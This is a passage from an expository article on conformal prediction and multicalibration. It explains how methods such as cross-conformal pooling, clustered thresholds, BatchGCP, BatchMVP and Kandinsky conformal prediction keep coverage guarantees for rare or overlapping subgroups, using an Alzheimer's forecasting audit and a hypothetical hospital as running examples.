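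The audit examined nine attributes, including age, education, race, diagnosis and the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. For each attribute, the team chose the highest-risk subgroup before looking at coverage. Sex has no obvious higher-risk group, so they chose men by convention. OASIS-3 lacked one attribute, which left 17 pairs of cohort and attribute. With two forecasters and two coverage targets, 90% and 95%, this made 68 combinations.

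In 57 of the 68 combinations, coverage was on target for the whole cohort but more than one percentage point below target in the high-risk subgroup. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to population-wide bands. But in the detailed results, the failure rate is 44% for a single threshold and 71% for separate thresholds, so the 57 are probably the combinations where at least one of these two standard methods failed. The published results for one of the two forecasters are consistent with this interpretation.

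With a single threshold, coverage fell short mainly in subgroups with high genetic risk or severe disease, by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall was zero across subgroups defined by sex, age, education or race, although coverage was about 5 points low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points low for people with little education.

### Rarity and heavy tails

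Zhong and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. One is *rarity*, which affects separate thresholds. Each of ten rounds on the ADNI data had only about 73 people for calibration, so a subgroup often had fewer than 19, and the textbook rule would then give an infinite band. They considered such a band useless to a clinician and used the subgroup's largest score instead.

Capping the threshold in this way gives up the formal guarantee, because average coverage is then n/(n+1), which is below the target. Coverage in the audit was almost exactly that, differing from k/(n+1) by an average of 0.2 percentage points across 1,346 small calibration groups in ADNI at the 95% target.

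The other cause is *heavy tails*, which matter when all groups share a single threshold. Suppose the hospital's overall threshold is 0.93, but 95% coverage of patients with the disorder would require 0.97. The overall threshold then fails to cover every patient in the group whose score lies between the two values. More data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the overall threshold more precise. In the audit's larger groups, coverage under a single threshold fell as the group's own threshold rose relative to the overall one, with a correlation of −0.83.

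Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% makes rarity a bigger problem, because the minimum number of labelled cases a group needs rises from 9 to 19. But heavy tails were a bigger problem at 90%, where the overall band is narrower.

### A repair in three parts

The repair first gives each subgroup its own threshold, which deals with heavy tails but makes the calibration groups small. It then enlarges those groups by *cross-conformal pooling*. The data are split into ten parts, and each part is scored by a model that was not trained on it. When one part serves as the test set, the scores from the other nine can all be used for calibration. This raised the typical calibration group, for one subgroup at one follow-up time, from about 17 visits to about 78.

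Finally, the repair applies a floor. If a subgroup's threshold is lower than the overall one, the overall one replaces it:

threshold for the group = max(group's own threshold, overall threshold)

A floor can only widen a band. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) instead pulls each group's threshold towards the overall one, more strongly when the group has few cases. Zhong and colleagues object to shrinkage that can lower thresholds as well as raise them, because it would lower the threshold of a heavy-tailed group, which needs a higher one.

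These are the results for several ADNI subgroups at the 95% target, with one of the forecasters:

| Subgroup | Test visits | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a cognitive test (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Severe dementia rating (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
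| Diagnosed Alzheimer's disease | 55 | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| Non-White | 81 | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |

Separate thresholds without pooling did worse than a single threshold for all six subgroups, so a hospital that sets a separate threshold for a small group without counting its cases can harm the people it meant to protect. Pooling without separate thresholds doesn't solve the problem either. It lowered coverage from 88.9% to 86.2%, against a 90% target, for people with at least one copy of APOE4, a common group with heavy tails.

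Across the 17 pairs of cohort and attribute, the repair raised coverage by an average of 4.3 points over a single threshold, and by 6.7 points for the clinical subgroups. It brought 91% of the high-risk subgroups up to the target, and its bands had a median width 1.2 times that of a pooled single-threshold band. For the severe dementia group at the 90% target, the bands were 2.1 times as wide. The method of Gibbs and colleagues achieved nearly the same coverage on the same scores, but its bands were wider for the clinical subgroups.

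Some of these gains are based on very few people. The severe dementia group had 40 test visits, so its improvement from 87.5% to 95% amounts to three visits. The improvement from the 72.5% achieved with separate thresholds to 95% amounts to nine visits, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The repair's guarantee is also weaker than its measured results might suggest. Cross-conformal pooling guarantees average coverage of only 1−2α, less a small term that depends on the number of parts. At a 95% target, that is slightly under 90% across the whole population. For each subgroup, the audit provides useful evidence of good coverage in two cohorts, but not a distribution-free guarantee.

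The remaining failures were mostly in intersections of two risk factors, where groups are both rare and heavy-tailed. For people with APOE4 and a severe dementia rating, a single threshold gave 64% coverage at the 90% target. Conditioning on APOE4 alone raised it only to 73%, because the dementia group's heavy tail was still mixed in with milder cases. Conditioning on both factors left about 12 calibration cases even after pooling, and at the 95% target the full repair reached only 91% for this group. That is close to the small-group formula's prediction, since a threshold set at the largest of 12 scores gives average coverage of 12/13, or 92%. For people with APOE4 and a low cognitive score, the floor raised coverage from 89% to 93%, still short of the 95% target.

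### Borrowing from groups that look similar

A group with too few cases could share a threshold with other groups whose scores have similar distributions. Ding and colleagues developed this idea for image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes, treating each true label as a group. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a single threshold set for 90% coverage achieved 89.8% overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

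*Clustered conformal prediction* uses part of the calibration data to summarize each class by several quantiles of its scores. A clustering algorithm then puts classes with similar summaries together, and the remaining calibration data are used to set one threshold per cluster. Classes with too few cases to summarize go into a "null" cluster, which uses the overall threshold.

Ding and colleagues tested single, separate and clustered thresholds on ImageNet with a 90% target. With an average of 20 calibration images per class, a single threshold missed the target by 5.2 percentage points in the average class, and separate thresholds missed it by 5.4. Clustering reduced the gap to 3.9 points, and its prediction sets contained 2.7 labels on average, compared with 23 for separate thresholds. At ten images per class, separate thresholds produced sets of 354 labels. Based on these experiments,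 they recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten cases, clustering at around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has 100.

The guarantee, however, belongs to the cluster. Coverage is at least 1−α for a random case from the cluster, and a small class inside it can do worse. If the score distributions of any two classes in the cluster never differ by more than ε (the largest gap between their cumulative curves), each class has coverage of at least

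1 − α − ε

The hospital can't show that ε is small for its rare group. Twenty-five scores determine a distribution only to within about 27 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even if the 25 patients' scores looked identical to those of a larger group, the data could support a guarantee of only about 68%. The clustering step also needs 19 cases to summarize a group at the 95% target, which would leave six for setting the threshold. With fewer than 19 cases for clustering, the disorder goes into the null cluster and gets the overall threshold again.

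### A new group drawn from a population of groups

Sometimes a group has no labelled cases, but many other groups do. For example, the hospital might have confirmed diagnoses for patients with 40 inherited disorders and want to make predictions for patients with a 41st. It can't simply combine the old cases and run split conformal prediction, because patients with the same disorder resemble one another more than they resemble the new patient.

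*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) treats the groups as random draws from a population of groups. If the hospital picks one patient at random from each of the 40 disorders, those 40 patients and a patient with the new disorder are exchangeable, and ordinary conformal prediction works. The number of groups must exceed 1/α − 1, so a 95% target requires at least 20 groups, however many patients each contains.

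Picking one patient per group discards most of the data, and the result depends on who is picked. Dunn and colleagues therefore also average over many such draws, which gives more stable sets but lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1−2α. They tested the methods on a study of 18 commercial drivers who slept three hours a night for up to nine nights, predicting the reaction times of a held-out driver. At a 90% target, a single draw per driver gave 94% coverage and repeated draws gave 95%. A third method, which pools the drivers' error distributions and is valid only as the number of groups grows, gave 87%.

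*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a method that uses every case without lowering the guarantee from 1−α to 1−2α. It gives each of K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among the group's scores. It assigns the remaining 1/(K+1) to an infinite score, which stands for the unseen group. The threshold is the lowest value at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. Average coverage is then at least 1−α and, without ties between groups, at most 1−α + 2/(K+1). With 40 disorders for calibration and a 95% target, average coverage would lie between 95% and 99.9%.

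Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) address a related problem in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, where the task of interest has few examples but a collection of similar tasks has more. Their method learns from the other tasks how to make smaller prediction sets, assuming that the tasks are exchangeable. In tests on language, images and drug discovery, it produced substantially smaller sets while keeping a marginal guarantee.

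In all of these methods the promise averages over groups. If J is a disorder drawn at random and c_J is the coverage among its patients, the hospital knows only that

E[c_J] ≥ 1−α

This guarantee has the same averaging problem as marginal coverage, but across disorders instead of patients. At 95%, one disorder in twenty could have no coverage, or one in five could have 75% coverage, if coverage were perfect for the rest. The guarantee also requires the new disorder to be drawn at random, so it does not apply when a hospital picks a disorder because its doctors suspect the model handles it badly.

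Lee and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee for repeated measurements, where the data contain several outcomes for each individual. Their *second-moment coverage* limits the average of individuals' squared error rates, which gives more weight to people with very high error rates. In simulations, this kept error rates low for nearly everyone. The prediction sets were only slightly larger when the underlying model was accurate, but much larger when it was not.

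### What a group can borrow safely

Dunn and colleagues also considered a new case from a group already in the data. They improved the nonconformity score by pulling the estimate of the group's mean towards the mean of all groups, but compared the new case only with cases from its own group. Borrowing from other groups in this way did not weaken the coverage guarantee for the group. In simulations with 20 cases per group, the adjusted score produced smaller sets when cases within each group varied widely, and sets of similar size otherwise.

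The hospital can do much the same with split conformal prediction. It can train its model on all patients outside the calibration set, including those with other inherited disorders, and choose a score that works well for rare conditions. As long as it fixes the model and score before looking at the 25 calibration patients, and sets the threshold using only those patients, the guarantee still applies to their disorder. A better score makes the prediction sets smaller but does not reduce the number of cases needed. Dunn and colleagues found that even with data borrowed from other groups, an existing group needs more than 1/α − 1 cases of its own before its sets can exclude any answer.

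## Covering many overlapping groups at once

Mondrian conformal prediction requires every patient to belong to exactly one group, but a 72-year-old woman with the inherited disorder belongs to at least three. If the hospital sets thresholds of 0.92 for women, 0.94 for patients over 70 and 0.97 for patients with the disorder, it has three different prediction sets for her and no rule for choosing between them.

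One way to remove the overlap is to divide patients into cells, one for each combination of group memberships. However, m overlapping groups can create 2^m cells with few cases in each (*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, 2026). Four groups make 16 cells, which can be manageable. In a simulation in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026), two methods that fitted a separate term for each of the 16 combinations reached accurate coverage in all four groups. Twenty groups make 1,048,576 cells, about 210 for every calibration case the hospital has. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, note that the guarantee for a group weakens as the division scatters its members over many small cells.

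### Taking the largest threshold

Barber and colleagues avoid using the cells by giving each person the largest threshold of any group they belong to, which is 0.97 for this patient. Coverage then holds in every group because each member's prediction set contains everything the group's own threshold would include.

Because the rule only raises thresholds, it can make prediction sets larger than necessary. The women's threshold of 0.92 already gives women 95% coverage. Raising it to 0.94 for women over 70 pushes coverage for women as a group above 95%.

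In *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on artificial data with 20 overlapping groups. Each case had ten yes-or-no features, and each answer to each feature defined a group. A "yes" made the outcome noisier, adding 1 unit of variance for the first feature, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. A case with ten "no" answers had only the base level of noise, but its ten groups averaged between 22.5 and 27 extra units of variance, so all ten thresholds were much too high for it. With a 90% target and 15,000 calibration cases, the largest-threshold rule covered nearly every group well above the target. A single threshold for everyone covered the noisy groups less often than the target and the quiet groups more often.

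The rule is less wasteful when the list of groups is short. The floor in the Alzheimer's repair is a version of it with two groups, the subgroup and the whole population.

### BatchGCP: adding up a term for each group

Jung and colleagues proposed a method called *BatchGCP*, which builds each person's threshold as a sum:

t(x) = t₀(x) + sum of λ_G over all groups G that contain x

Here t₀ is any starting threshold and λ_G is a correction for group G. If the hospital starts at 0.93 and the corrections are −0.01 for women, +0.01 for patients over 70 and +0.04 for the disorder, the 72-year-old woman gets a threshold of 0.97. A 40-year-old man without the disorder gets 0.93.

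BatchGCP chooses all the corrections together by *quantile regression*, which means minimizing the average *pinball loss* over the calibration cases. For a threshold t and a score s, the loss is

(1−α)(s − t) if s > t

α(t − s) if s ≤ t

At a 95% target, each score above the threshold adds 0.95 times its distance from the threshold to the loss, and each score below adds 0.05 times its distance. Raising a single threshold by a tiny amount therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 times that amount for each score above it and increases the loss by 0.05 times that amount for each score below it. These effects cancel when 19 scores fall below the threshold for every one above it, which is 95% coverage.

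The same reasoning works inside each group. Changing λ_G moves only the thresholds of G's members. If coverage in G were too low, raising λ_G would reduce the loss, so the loss would not yet be at its minimum. So at the minimum, every group on the list has the target coverage, however the groups overlap. Coverage is exact if the regression uses the true distribution and the scores have no ties. Finding the minimum is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly.

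The guarantee covers the listed groups but not their intersections. Patients over 70 with the disorder could have 88% coverage if younger patients with the disorder have more than 95%. The hospital can list the intersection as another group, but then it needs enough cases in that group too.

### BatchMVP: coverage at each threshold value

BatchGCP does not guarantee multivalid coverage, which requires meeting the coverage target at each threshold value within a group, as well as across the group as a whole. With that stronger guarantee, 95% would still be the right figure for a doctor who considered a patient's threshold as well as the patient's groups.

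Jung and colleagues achieve this with a second method, *BatchMVP*, which repairs thresholds one step at a time:

1. It rounds all thresholds to a fixed grid, so that many patients share each value.
2. For every group G and threshold value v, it multiplies the share of patients in G with threshold v by the square of their coverage error.
3. It takes the pair with the largest result and shifts the threshold for those patients until their coverage is as close to the target as the grid allows.
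4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the total error in every group is below a tolerance η.

Repairing coverage for women can disturb coverage for patients over 70, so the method may have to return to a group several times. The repairs must eventually end, because each one lowers the average pinball loss by at least a minimum amount. If the scores cluster no more densely than a limit ρ, the method makes at most 32ρ³/η² repairs.

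When the method stops, the coverage error for a pair is at most

√(η / P(X ∈ G and t(X) = v))

so rare pairs can still have large errors. If the 25 patients with the disorder were spread evenly over five threshold values, each pair would contain 0.1% of the population. Keeping its error within 5 percentage points would require η = 0.0000025. Each pair would also have only five calibration cases, and a threshold with 80% coverage would cover all five about a third of the time.

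The formal guarantee for new patients needs far more data than the hospital has. With 5,000 cases, 20 groups, 11 repairs, η = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound adds about 78 to the tolerance, even for the most favourable value of ρ. The error it limits can never exceed 1.

### The test on US Census data

Jung and colleagues also used data from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict people's incomes in the ten largest US states. In each state they used 60% of the data to train the model, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They set a 90% coverage target for seven overlapping groups, five defined by race and two by sex, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits.

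In California, BatchGCP and BatchMVP both came very close to the target coverage in all seven groups. BatchGCP was slightly closer within groups, while BatchMVP had smaller errors at individual threshold values. A single threshold was too low for some groups and too high for others. The largest-threshold rule clearly exceeded the target in two groups and generally gave much larger sets. BatchMVP needed an average of 10.6 repairs in California, 10.8 in Texas and 11.3 in New York. Both methods took a few seconds to calibrate on tens of thousands of cases.

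These results are good evidence that the methods handle overlapping groups, but weak evidence that they handle rare ones. Of the survey's nine race codes, the experiment left out the four with the least data.

### Why plain quantile regression covers too little

BatchGCP fits its thresholds to the calibration cases, so with limited data they can cover slightly too few new cases. Suppose the hospital lists only two groups, patients with the disorder and everyone else. The pinball loss for the 25 patients with the disorder is lowest at the 24th-smallest score, because 0.95 × 25 is 23.75. By the ranking argument, average coverage for a new patient with the disorder is 24/26, or 92.3%. Split conformal prediction avoids this shortfall by including the new patient in the ranking, so it uses the 25th-smallest score.

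The shortfall grows when the regression has many terms relative to the number of calibration cases, because the regression can then fit those cases' scores more closely. In simulations with a 90% target, Gibbs and colleagues found noticeable under-coverage when the number of terms was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration cases.

With a single threshold, the hospital can just move up to a slightly higher score, but a regression with many terms has no correction that simple. One option is to add the same constant to everyone's threshold, and Min and colleagues describe a version of BatchGCP that does this in an extra conformal step. The constant can restore average coverage, but a group whose own correction was too small may still have coverage below the target.

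### Adding the new patient to the regression

Gibbs and colleagues solve the problem by including the new patient in the fit. They start from the weighted equation introduced earlier:

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] = 0

They require it for every weight f in a chosen class. For group coverage, the class contains each group's indicator, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and all weighted sums of these indicators. (The same equation also protects against some changes in which patients arrive.)

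For a new patient, the method considers each candidate diagnosis in turn:

1. It computes the score the candidate would have if it were the true diagnosis.
2. It adds the patient, with this score, to the 5,000 calibration cases.
3. It runs the quantile regression on all 5,001 cases, with one term per group.
4. It keeps the candidate if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the patient.

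With a single constant term, these steps reproduce split conformal prediction.

To see why the method works, consider the moment when the candidate is the true diagnosis. Let S_i be the score of case i and ĝ the fitted threshold function. At the minimum of the pinball loss, a small change in the direction of any weight f cannot reduce the loss. If no score lies exactly on its threshold, this means that

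(1/(n+1)) · Σ f(X_i) · (1{S_i ≤ ĝ(X_i)} − (1−α)) = 0

where the sum runs over all n+1 cases. The regression treats the new patient exactly like the others, and the cases are exchangeable, so all n+1 terms have the same expected value. Since they sum to zero, that value is zero. For the new patient this is the weighted equation, because S ≤ ĝ(X) is the condition for keeping the true diagnosis.

In practice some scores do lie exactly on the threshold, because a regression with d terms usually passes through about d points. The method counts these cases as covered, which can only raise coverage. For independent draws, Gibbs and colleagues obtain

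1−α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1−α + d / ((n+1)·P(X ∈ G))

for each of the d groups on the list. The lower bound holds for every distribution, and the upper bound requires scores with a continuous distribution.

If the method rejects a score, it also rejects all higher ones, so it only has to find one cutoff for each patient rather than run a new regression for every possible score, which would be slow. Gibbs and colleagues fit the regression once on the calibration data and then update it with little extra computation for each new patient.

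### How wide the rare group's sets can become

With 20 groups and a 95% target, the upper bound on coverage for patients with the disorder is the target plus 20/(5,001 × 0.005) = 0.80, or 175%. This is uninformative because coverage can never exceed 100%. For a group containing half of all patients, the bound is only 0.8 percentage points above the target. The bound is informative only for groups with more than about 400 calibration cases, or 8% of the hospital's patients.

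The lower bound still guarantees 95% average coverage for patients with the disorder, but their prediction sets may have to be very wide. For a group with 18 or fewer calibration cases, the sets contain every possible answer. Suppose a new member's candidate score lies above the fitted threshold. Raising the group's correction by one small unit would then reduce the regression's loss by 0.95 on the new patient and increase it by at most 18 × 0.05 = 0.90 on the others. The regression would therefore keep raising the threshold until it reached the candidate score, however high. Fitting all groups together resolves conflicts between them, but each group still needs at least 19 calibration cases before its sets can exclude any answer.

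Long lists of groups also have drawbacks. In a simulation where none of the features was related to the outcome, Gibbs and colleagues found that prediction intervals became longer as they added features. The largest coverage error for a given calibration sample also grew, though less than with plain quantile regression. The hospital should therefore list only the groups it has reason to worry about.

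A weight can also be a quantity rather than a yes or no. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration. Their weights included the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. At a 90% target, their method had the right coverage on average and under each of these four weightings, while a single threshold had it only on average. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest percentage of each population, although these communities were not listed as groups.

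### What randomised sets buy and cost

The upper bound is loose because the method always keeps candidates that lie exactly on the threshold. A randomised version by Gibbs and colleagues keeps them only some of the time. Its average coverage is exactly 1−α in every listed group, even when the scores are not continuous.

With only two groups, patients with the disorder and everyone else, the randomised method sets the threshold at the 25th-smallest of the 25 scores 70% of the time and at the 24th-smallest the other 30%. Average coverage is (24 + 0.7)/26 = 95%, compared with 96.2% if the hospital always used the 25th.

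Randomising also affects groups below the minimum size. In a group with ten cases, each patient would have a 45% chance of receiving the set of all answers, and would otherwise receive a set based on the group's largest score. This raises average coverage from 90.9% to 95%, but nearly half of the patients learn nothing from their sets.

Because of the random draw, two patients with identical records can receive different sets, and a doctor who runs the system twice for one patient may get a different set each time. The hospital would have to fix the draw in advance, since choosing the more convenient of two sets would break the guarantee. Coverage is also exact only on average over calibration samples and random draws.

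### Guarantees for the calibration sample in hand

Plain quantile regression has an advantage here, because its guarantees apply to the particular calibration sample. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of that sample, the result of Jung and colleagues for BatchGCP limits the coverage error in every group to the order of

( (ln(1/δ) + d·ln n) / (n·P(X ∈ G)²) )^(1/4)

The error shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much. The result also assumes that the scores do not cluster too densely.

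Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, analysed the same regression without that assumption and found a much better rate. With high probability, the shortfall in every group is at most of the order of

√( (α/P(X ∈ G)) · (d·ln n + t)/n ) + (d·ln n + t)/(n·P(X ∈ G))

where a larger t gives more confidence. Halving the first term takes only four times as much data. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method that sets thresholds in this way can have a better rate for errors in both directions, according to a lower bound that Duchi takes from earlier work with Areces, Cheng and Kuditipudi.

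Deng and colleagues reach a similar rate with a different method. They build separate prediction sets for each group. A learning algorithm then uses fresh data to combine them into one predictor whose error rate in each group is not much higher than that of the group's own sets. The extra error depends on the number of cases in the group and only on the logarithm of the number of groups. The algorithm counts only misses, so its guarantee does not limit the size of the sets.

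Duchi compared plain regression with the method of Gibbs and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The calibration data had 10,000 images, target coverage was 90%, and the groups were random slices of the test images. Both methods stayed near the target in each slice, while coverage under a single threshold varied much more. Over all images, plain regression covered slightly less than 90% and the other method slightly more, but plain regression was about 8,000 times faster.

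Its bias appears to be on the order of √(d/n), compared with d/n for the method of Gibbs and colleagues. Duchi leaves open how best to correct this bias. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) proposes three corrections, but none is best on both interval length and error in the weighted equation.

### Kandinsky conformal prediction

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the regression to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the record. The hospital could then list "patients with the disorder who have lupus" as a group. The method adds that group's correction to the threshold only when it considers lupus as a candidate diagnosis for a patient with the disorder.

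Like BatchGCP, the method fits one regression for all future patients. Its coverage error for the sample in hand is at most of the order of

(1/P(X ∈ G)) · ( √(d/n) + d/n + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

with no assumption about how densely the scores cluster, because a small amount of random noise can break ties. (For groups that depend on the answer, P(X ∈ G) becomes the probability that the record and answer together fall in the group.) Bairaktari and colleagues also describe a version that adds the new case to the regression, as Gibbs and colleagues do. Its average error shrinks faster, in proportion to d/n, but it has to run new regressions for every patient.

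The table compares the bounds for 5,000 cases, 20 groups and 95% confidence, where a confidence level applies. Most of the bounds contain unspecified constants, which are set to 1 here, so the figures are rough.

| Bound | What it limits | Group with half of all patients | Inherited disorder (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Error in either direction, for this sample | 61 points | Over 100 points |
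| Duchi | Shortfall, for this sample | 13 points | Over 100 points |
| Bairaktari and colleagues | Error in either direction, for this sample | 21 points | Over 100 points |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Average over samples | No shortfall, excess up to 0.8 points | No shortfall, excess up to 80 points |

For the disorder, only the lower bound from Gibbs and colleagues is useful. If the hospital wants a guarantee for the sample it has, the earlier binomial calculation for the 25 patients alone gives a much stronger one (88.7% coverage) than any of these joint bounds.

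Bairaktari and colleagues also allow fractional membership, where a case belongs to a group with some probability. They tested this on census data from 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state. For each test person, the method used estimated probabilities of living in each state instead of the person's actual state. In the average state, its coverage was closer to the target than that of a single threshold or the largest-threshold rule.

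A second test involved detecting toxic online comments. Its 16 overlapping groups were defined by the demographic attributes a comment mentioned and by whether it was toxic. Kandinsky conformal prediction had the smallest average coverage error when there were more than about 500 calibration cases per group. With 250 per group, it did worse than setting one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest.

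## Making confidence numbers hold in every group

A doctor may prefer a single diagnosis with a confidence number to a list of candidates. Multicalibration requires that number to match the actual accuracy within every listed group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration and introduced a method for achieving it, which predates BatchMVP and resembles its step-by-step repairs.

### The correction loop

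Assume for now that the hospital knows exactly how often the system is right in any set of patients. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts from any confidence values, such as 50% for everyone or the output of an existing model.
2. For a group and a confidence level, it compares the stated confidence of the group's members at that level with the fraction whose diagnosis is correct.
3. If the two differ by more than a tolerance τ, it adds the difference to the confidence of all these patients, and cuts off any value that would fall below 0 or above 1.
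4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every group is within the tolerance at every level.

A confidence level here is a narrow bin, such as 70% to 80%. The algorithm skips bins that contain only a tiny part of a group, and at the end it gives everyone in a bin the bin's average value.

Suppose there are only three kinds of patient, all equally common. The system is right for 60% of younger women, 80% of older women and 70% of older men, and it reports 70% confidence for everyone. The listed groups are women and people over 70, so older women belong to both.

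The system is calibrated overall, because the three rates average 70%, and for women, whose rates also average 70%. But it is right for 75% of people over 70, so the loop begins with that group. The last column of the table gives the average squared gap between stated confidence and true rate, in squared percentage points.

| Correction | Actual rate | Younger women | Older women | Older men | Squared error |
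|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66.7 |
| Over 70, stated 70% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 50.0 |
| Women, stated 70% | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 16.7 |
| Women, stated 75% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 75% | 8.3 |
| Over 70, stated 75% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0 |

The first correction separates older women from younger women, which reveals an error among women that was not visible in the average. It also makes the confidence less accurate for older men, for whom 70% was already right, but the last correction undoes this.

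The loop doesn't always reach the true rates, as it does here. With a tolerance of six percentage points, it would have stopped before making any correction, because the largest error in either group was five points. The confidences for younger and older women would each have stayed wrong by ten points.

### Why the loop must end

Squared error falls at every step, even when some patients' values get worse. Take the patients affected by one correction. Let e be the gap between a patient's true rate and stated confidence, and let d be the average of e over these patients. The correction adds d to each confidence, so each gap becomes e − d, and

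average of (e − d)² = average of e² − 2d · (average of e) + d² = average of e² − d²

If these patients make up a share w of the population, the squared error over everyone falls by w·d². In the first correction above, w is 2/3 and d is 5 points, so the error falls by 16.7. Cutting values off at 0 or 1 can only bring them closer to the truth.

Squared error cannot fall below zero, and each correction removes at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited. If every group has at least a share γ of the population and the bins have width h, the loop ignores bins with less than a fraction τh of a group. Each correction then lowers the error by at least τ² · τhγ. Starting from 50% for everyone, the error is at most 1/4, so the loop makes at most

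1 / (4τ³hγ)

corrections. For a tolerance of 5 points, ten bins and the inherited disorder's share of 0.5%, this is 4 million. The real number is usually far smaller, since most corrections lower the error by more than the minimum.

The same argument shows that the hospital doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy, at least when it knows the true rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the loop can start from any existing model and produce one whose squared error is no higher, apart from a small allowance for rounding. Any large change the loop makes to the original model's predictions improves them.

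The hospital can only estimate the rates from its 5,000 calibration cases, so the loop can change a correct confidence number because of chance variation. Suppose five of the 25 patients with the disorder receive a confidence of 90%, and the true rate for such patients is also 90%. The system will still be right for three or fewer of the five about 8% of the time, and the loop would then lower their confidence by at least 30 points.

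The risk grows because the loop uses earlier results to decide which patients to look at next. Drawing fresh cases for every correction would be safe but expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put a filter between the loop and the data. The loop submits its stated confidence for a set of patients, and the filter returns a noisy estimate of the actual rate only if the two are far apart. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for hiding the influence of any single record, and it keeps the loop from fitting the peculiarities of the sample. With |C| groups, the number of cases required is of the order of

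ln|C| / (τ^5.5 · γ^1.5)

For 20 groups, a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum share of 0.5%, this comes to about 120 billion cases if the unspecified constant is 1. Later methods need far fewer cases, but many also measure the error differently.

### What a small total error allows inside a rare group

The definition used so far compares stated and actual rates inside each group. Much of the later literature uses a different scale, which is easy to overlook. For a group G and confidence values v, it defines the group's error as

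error(G) = Σ_v | E[ 1{X ∈ G} · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] |

and requires it to be at most ε for every group. As before, f(X) is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct. The indicator 1{X ∈ G} removes everyone outside the group from the sum, but the average still runs over the whole population. The result is the calibration error inside the group multiplied by the group's share π. A limit of ε on the total therefore allows an error of

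ε/π

inside the group.

For a group with half of all patients, limiting the total error to 0.01 keeps the average error to at most two percentage points. The same limit guarantees nothing for patients with the inherited disorder, because the group's total error would be only 0.005 even if the system reported 100% confidence for all of them and were wrong every time. To limit the average error inside this group to 5 percentage points, the hospital needs ε = 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025.

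*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) compares the scales in use. One of them lies between these two and weights errors by the square root of the group's share. The table shows how much the scales differ for the hospital.

| Weight on the error inside a group | Limit at ε = 0.01, half of all patients | Limit at ε = 0.01, inherited disorder | ε needed for a 5-point limit in the disorder |
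|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share | 2 points | None | 0.00025 |
| Square root of the share | 1.4 points | 14 points | 0.0035 |
| No weight | 1 point | 1 point | 0.05 |

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose the unweighted scale and also applied it to each confidence level within a group. They noted that a predictor could otherwise meet the requirement simply by spreading people over so many confidence values that the error at each one was negligible.

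Small groups' measured errors are mostly chance, which is a reason to give these groups less weight. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's measured error by the standard deviation it would have if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, and report the largest result. Without this step, the metric became noisy in their experiments. If 25 of a hospital's 5,000 patients have a disorder, and their confidence values are similar to those of the whole hospital, the group has a weight of √(25/5,000), or 0.07. An error of 50 points in that group would then count as much as an error of 3.5 points over the whole hospital. The metric is good for finding errors that the data can prove, but a low value doesn't show that a rare group's confidence values are right.

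### How many cases multicalibration takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established that multicalibration requires about ε⁻³ cases, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted share-weighted error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data. Plain calibration requires about ε⁻² cases, because a system can estimate its overall accuracy and report that number for everyone.

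Earlier upper bounds were much higher. Converted to the same measure of error, the original algorithm's guarantee requires about ε⁻⁷ cases. Methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to ε⁻⁴, and a 2025 algorithm reduced it to ε⁻³.

The ε⁻³ rate applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. That number can be capped at any fixed power of 1/ε, and the hard instances in the proof need only a power of log(1/ε) groups. The rate does not apply to a fixed list of groups. A list of m overlapping groups creates at most 2^m cells, and a system can report the observed accuracy in each one. This takes about 2^m · ε⁻² cases, which grows only as ε⁻² when m is fixed.

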